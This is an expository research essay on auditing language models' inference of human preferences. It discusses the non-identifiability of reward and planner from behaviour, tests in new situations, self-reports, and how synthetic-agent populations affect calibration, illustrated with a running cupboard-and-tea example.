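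*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides a good template for the fitting in step 5. It studies language models playing three games in which private and shared interests conflict. For each model, it jointly estimates what the model valued, how precisely it chose, how much it discounted the future, how often it planned only one step ahead, and how often it repeated itself or chose without regard to value. Estimating these together matters because a move that looks selfish may come from poor planning. The fitted formula predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning, and formulas fitted in one game were still useful in the others.

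These parameters describe how language models play, which may differ from how they predict people will play. Liu, Geng and colleagues fitted behavioural formulas to predictions about people, but only for gambles. Abels and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that recovered what language models assume about their opponents' reasoning in simple games, which is closer to what the audit needs.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

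The audit can use synthetic agents to measure how much a language model allows for habit, error or temptation, but not how much each of these affects a real person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation would not be enough to determine this.

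They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three explanations that always fit:

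- The person is rational and gets a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other.
- The person is anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and has exactly the opposite reward function.
- The person has no preferences and simply follows a fixed rule that produces this behaviour.

The Boltzmann formula is a simple example of the same result, because reversing the signs of both β and the values leaves its probabilities unchanged. If Ana opens the left cupboard 73% of the time, she may value it one unit more than the right one and have β = 1, or value it one unit less and have β = −1. She may also have no preference and go left 73% of the time out of habit.

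Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice among the three, because all of them are about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three adds only a few short instructions to a program for the behaviour.

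A realistic explanation needs more information because its planner has to specify the size of every bias a person has. For example, an irrelevant number that people have just seen may influence what they would pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if we had a realistic planner, reversing both it and the reward function would give an explanation of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

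The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that every realistic explanation is more complex than the three simple ones.

In practice, it is harder to tell whether the person who ate the doughnut wanted it or gave in to temptation than to rule out that shoppers hate everything they buy. The 2015 method can distinguish wanting from temptation only because it allows for a few specific flaws, each with its own formula. When the agent is a language model, researchers can also examine its internal state, which they cannot do in the same way with a person. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses this internal state to investigate whether a model's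 poor moves in a grid world come from false beliefs, unsuitable preferences or a failure to act on them.

### How a language model chooses an explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, because people often agree about each other's motives. They call these normative assumptions and show that they cannot be learned by observing behaviour. But text contains more than behaviour. People also write about what they wanted, what they regret and why they think others acted as they did. If language models form partial representations of people's beliefs and desires from text, as Andreas argues, they probably learn many of these normative assumptions.

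This lets a language model choose among explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, but its choice may still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A language model's assumptions could therefore depend on whose writing it was trained on and on how the prompt describes the situation. An audit can show, for example, that a model treats a repeated action as a preference unless the prompt mentions a habit, but not whether that is the right way to interpret a particular person.

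### Known payoffs, new situations and asking people

Researchers can learn more by adding evidence or assumptions. For example, they can pay people to reach an assigned goal, so that the reward is known and only the planner is uncertain. They can then compare a language model's likelihoods with how often people take each action. This can show whether people's most frequent action is the best one. When it isn't, as with Ana's coffee, assuming Boltzmann rationality can make researchers infer the wrong goal, however much data they have.

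In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) go further and train a network to infer rewards directly from examples of behaviour with known rewards. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its inferences approach the best possible as the data grow. In robot tasks, it worked even with very poor demonstrations, to the extent that they contained information about the reward. The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in the training data, but someone who plans carefully for a cash prize may still open cupboards out of habit at home. Paying people also doesn't ensure that money is all they want, since they may value certainty or want to finish quickly.

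Predictions can be tested in new situations without payment. If the tea moves to the right cupboard, a person who likes tea should usually follow it, while a person who goes left out of habit should not. The table is based on the assumption that people answer questions honestly and understand their own motives.

| Explanation of Ana's behaviour | Opens left, where the tea is | Opens right after the tea moves there | Answer to "Do you prefer tea?" |
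|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea and usually picks the better option | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Prefers coffee and usually picks the worse option | 73% | 73% | No |
| No preference, with a habit of going left | 73% | 27% | No |
| No preference, with a habit of going to the tea | 73% | 73% | No |

Moving the tea tests a specific rule about the left cupboard, but the other three explanations make the same prediction as each other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, points out that observations can never change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. New situations can rule out particular combinations of goal and flaw, but others will always fit. Testing in new situations is still well worth doing, because the simple habits it can detect are probably much more common than the strange explanations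 it can't.

Asking Ana can distinguish between explanations that fit her opening the cupboard equally well, such as a preference for tea and a habit of going to it. But her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she is honest and knows her own motives. An anti-rational Ana might say the opposite of what she wants. More realistically, people's reports about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases. Interviews can test whether the person recognises and endorses an inferred goal. This doesn't prove what caused the action, but it is often the most useful standard for an assistant that helps someone with everyday tasks.

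### From synthetic agents to people

A language model could pass the whole audit and still misjudge people. Researchers program only the flaws they think of, usually one at a time. As Schwarzer and colleagues note, real people show many flaws at once, including some that nobody has modelled. The template also records every relevant action in clear sentences, while a description of a real kitchen may leave out whatever distracted Ana. A model like the one in BIP-ALM, which learned from a planner's actions, might do well only on agents from that planner.

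The exact posterior is correct only for the population that the researchers programmed. Suppose an observer who doesn't know Ana sees her open the left cupboard 13 times and the right one 7 times. If half of all agents have the habit, the probability that she wants tea is 44%. If a tenth of them have it, the probability is 87%, and if nine-tenths have it, 12%. A language model trained to give 44% would be perfectly calibrated in an audit that used the first population, but badly wrong in the other two. Researchers would have to measure how common the habit is among real people, because they can't learn this from synthetic agents.

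An assistant may also predict behaviour accurately but still help poorly. *Position* (2024), a paper on tests of language models' social reasoning, found that many open models could predict a partner's behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. An audit should therefore also measure what the assistant does after inferring the goal.

Failing the audit is more informative than passing it. If a model is given an agent's error rate and still treats each action as nearly deliberate, we have little reason to trust its likelihoods for people whose error rates are unknown.
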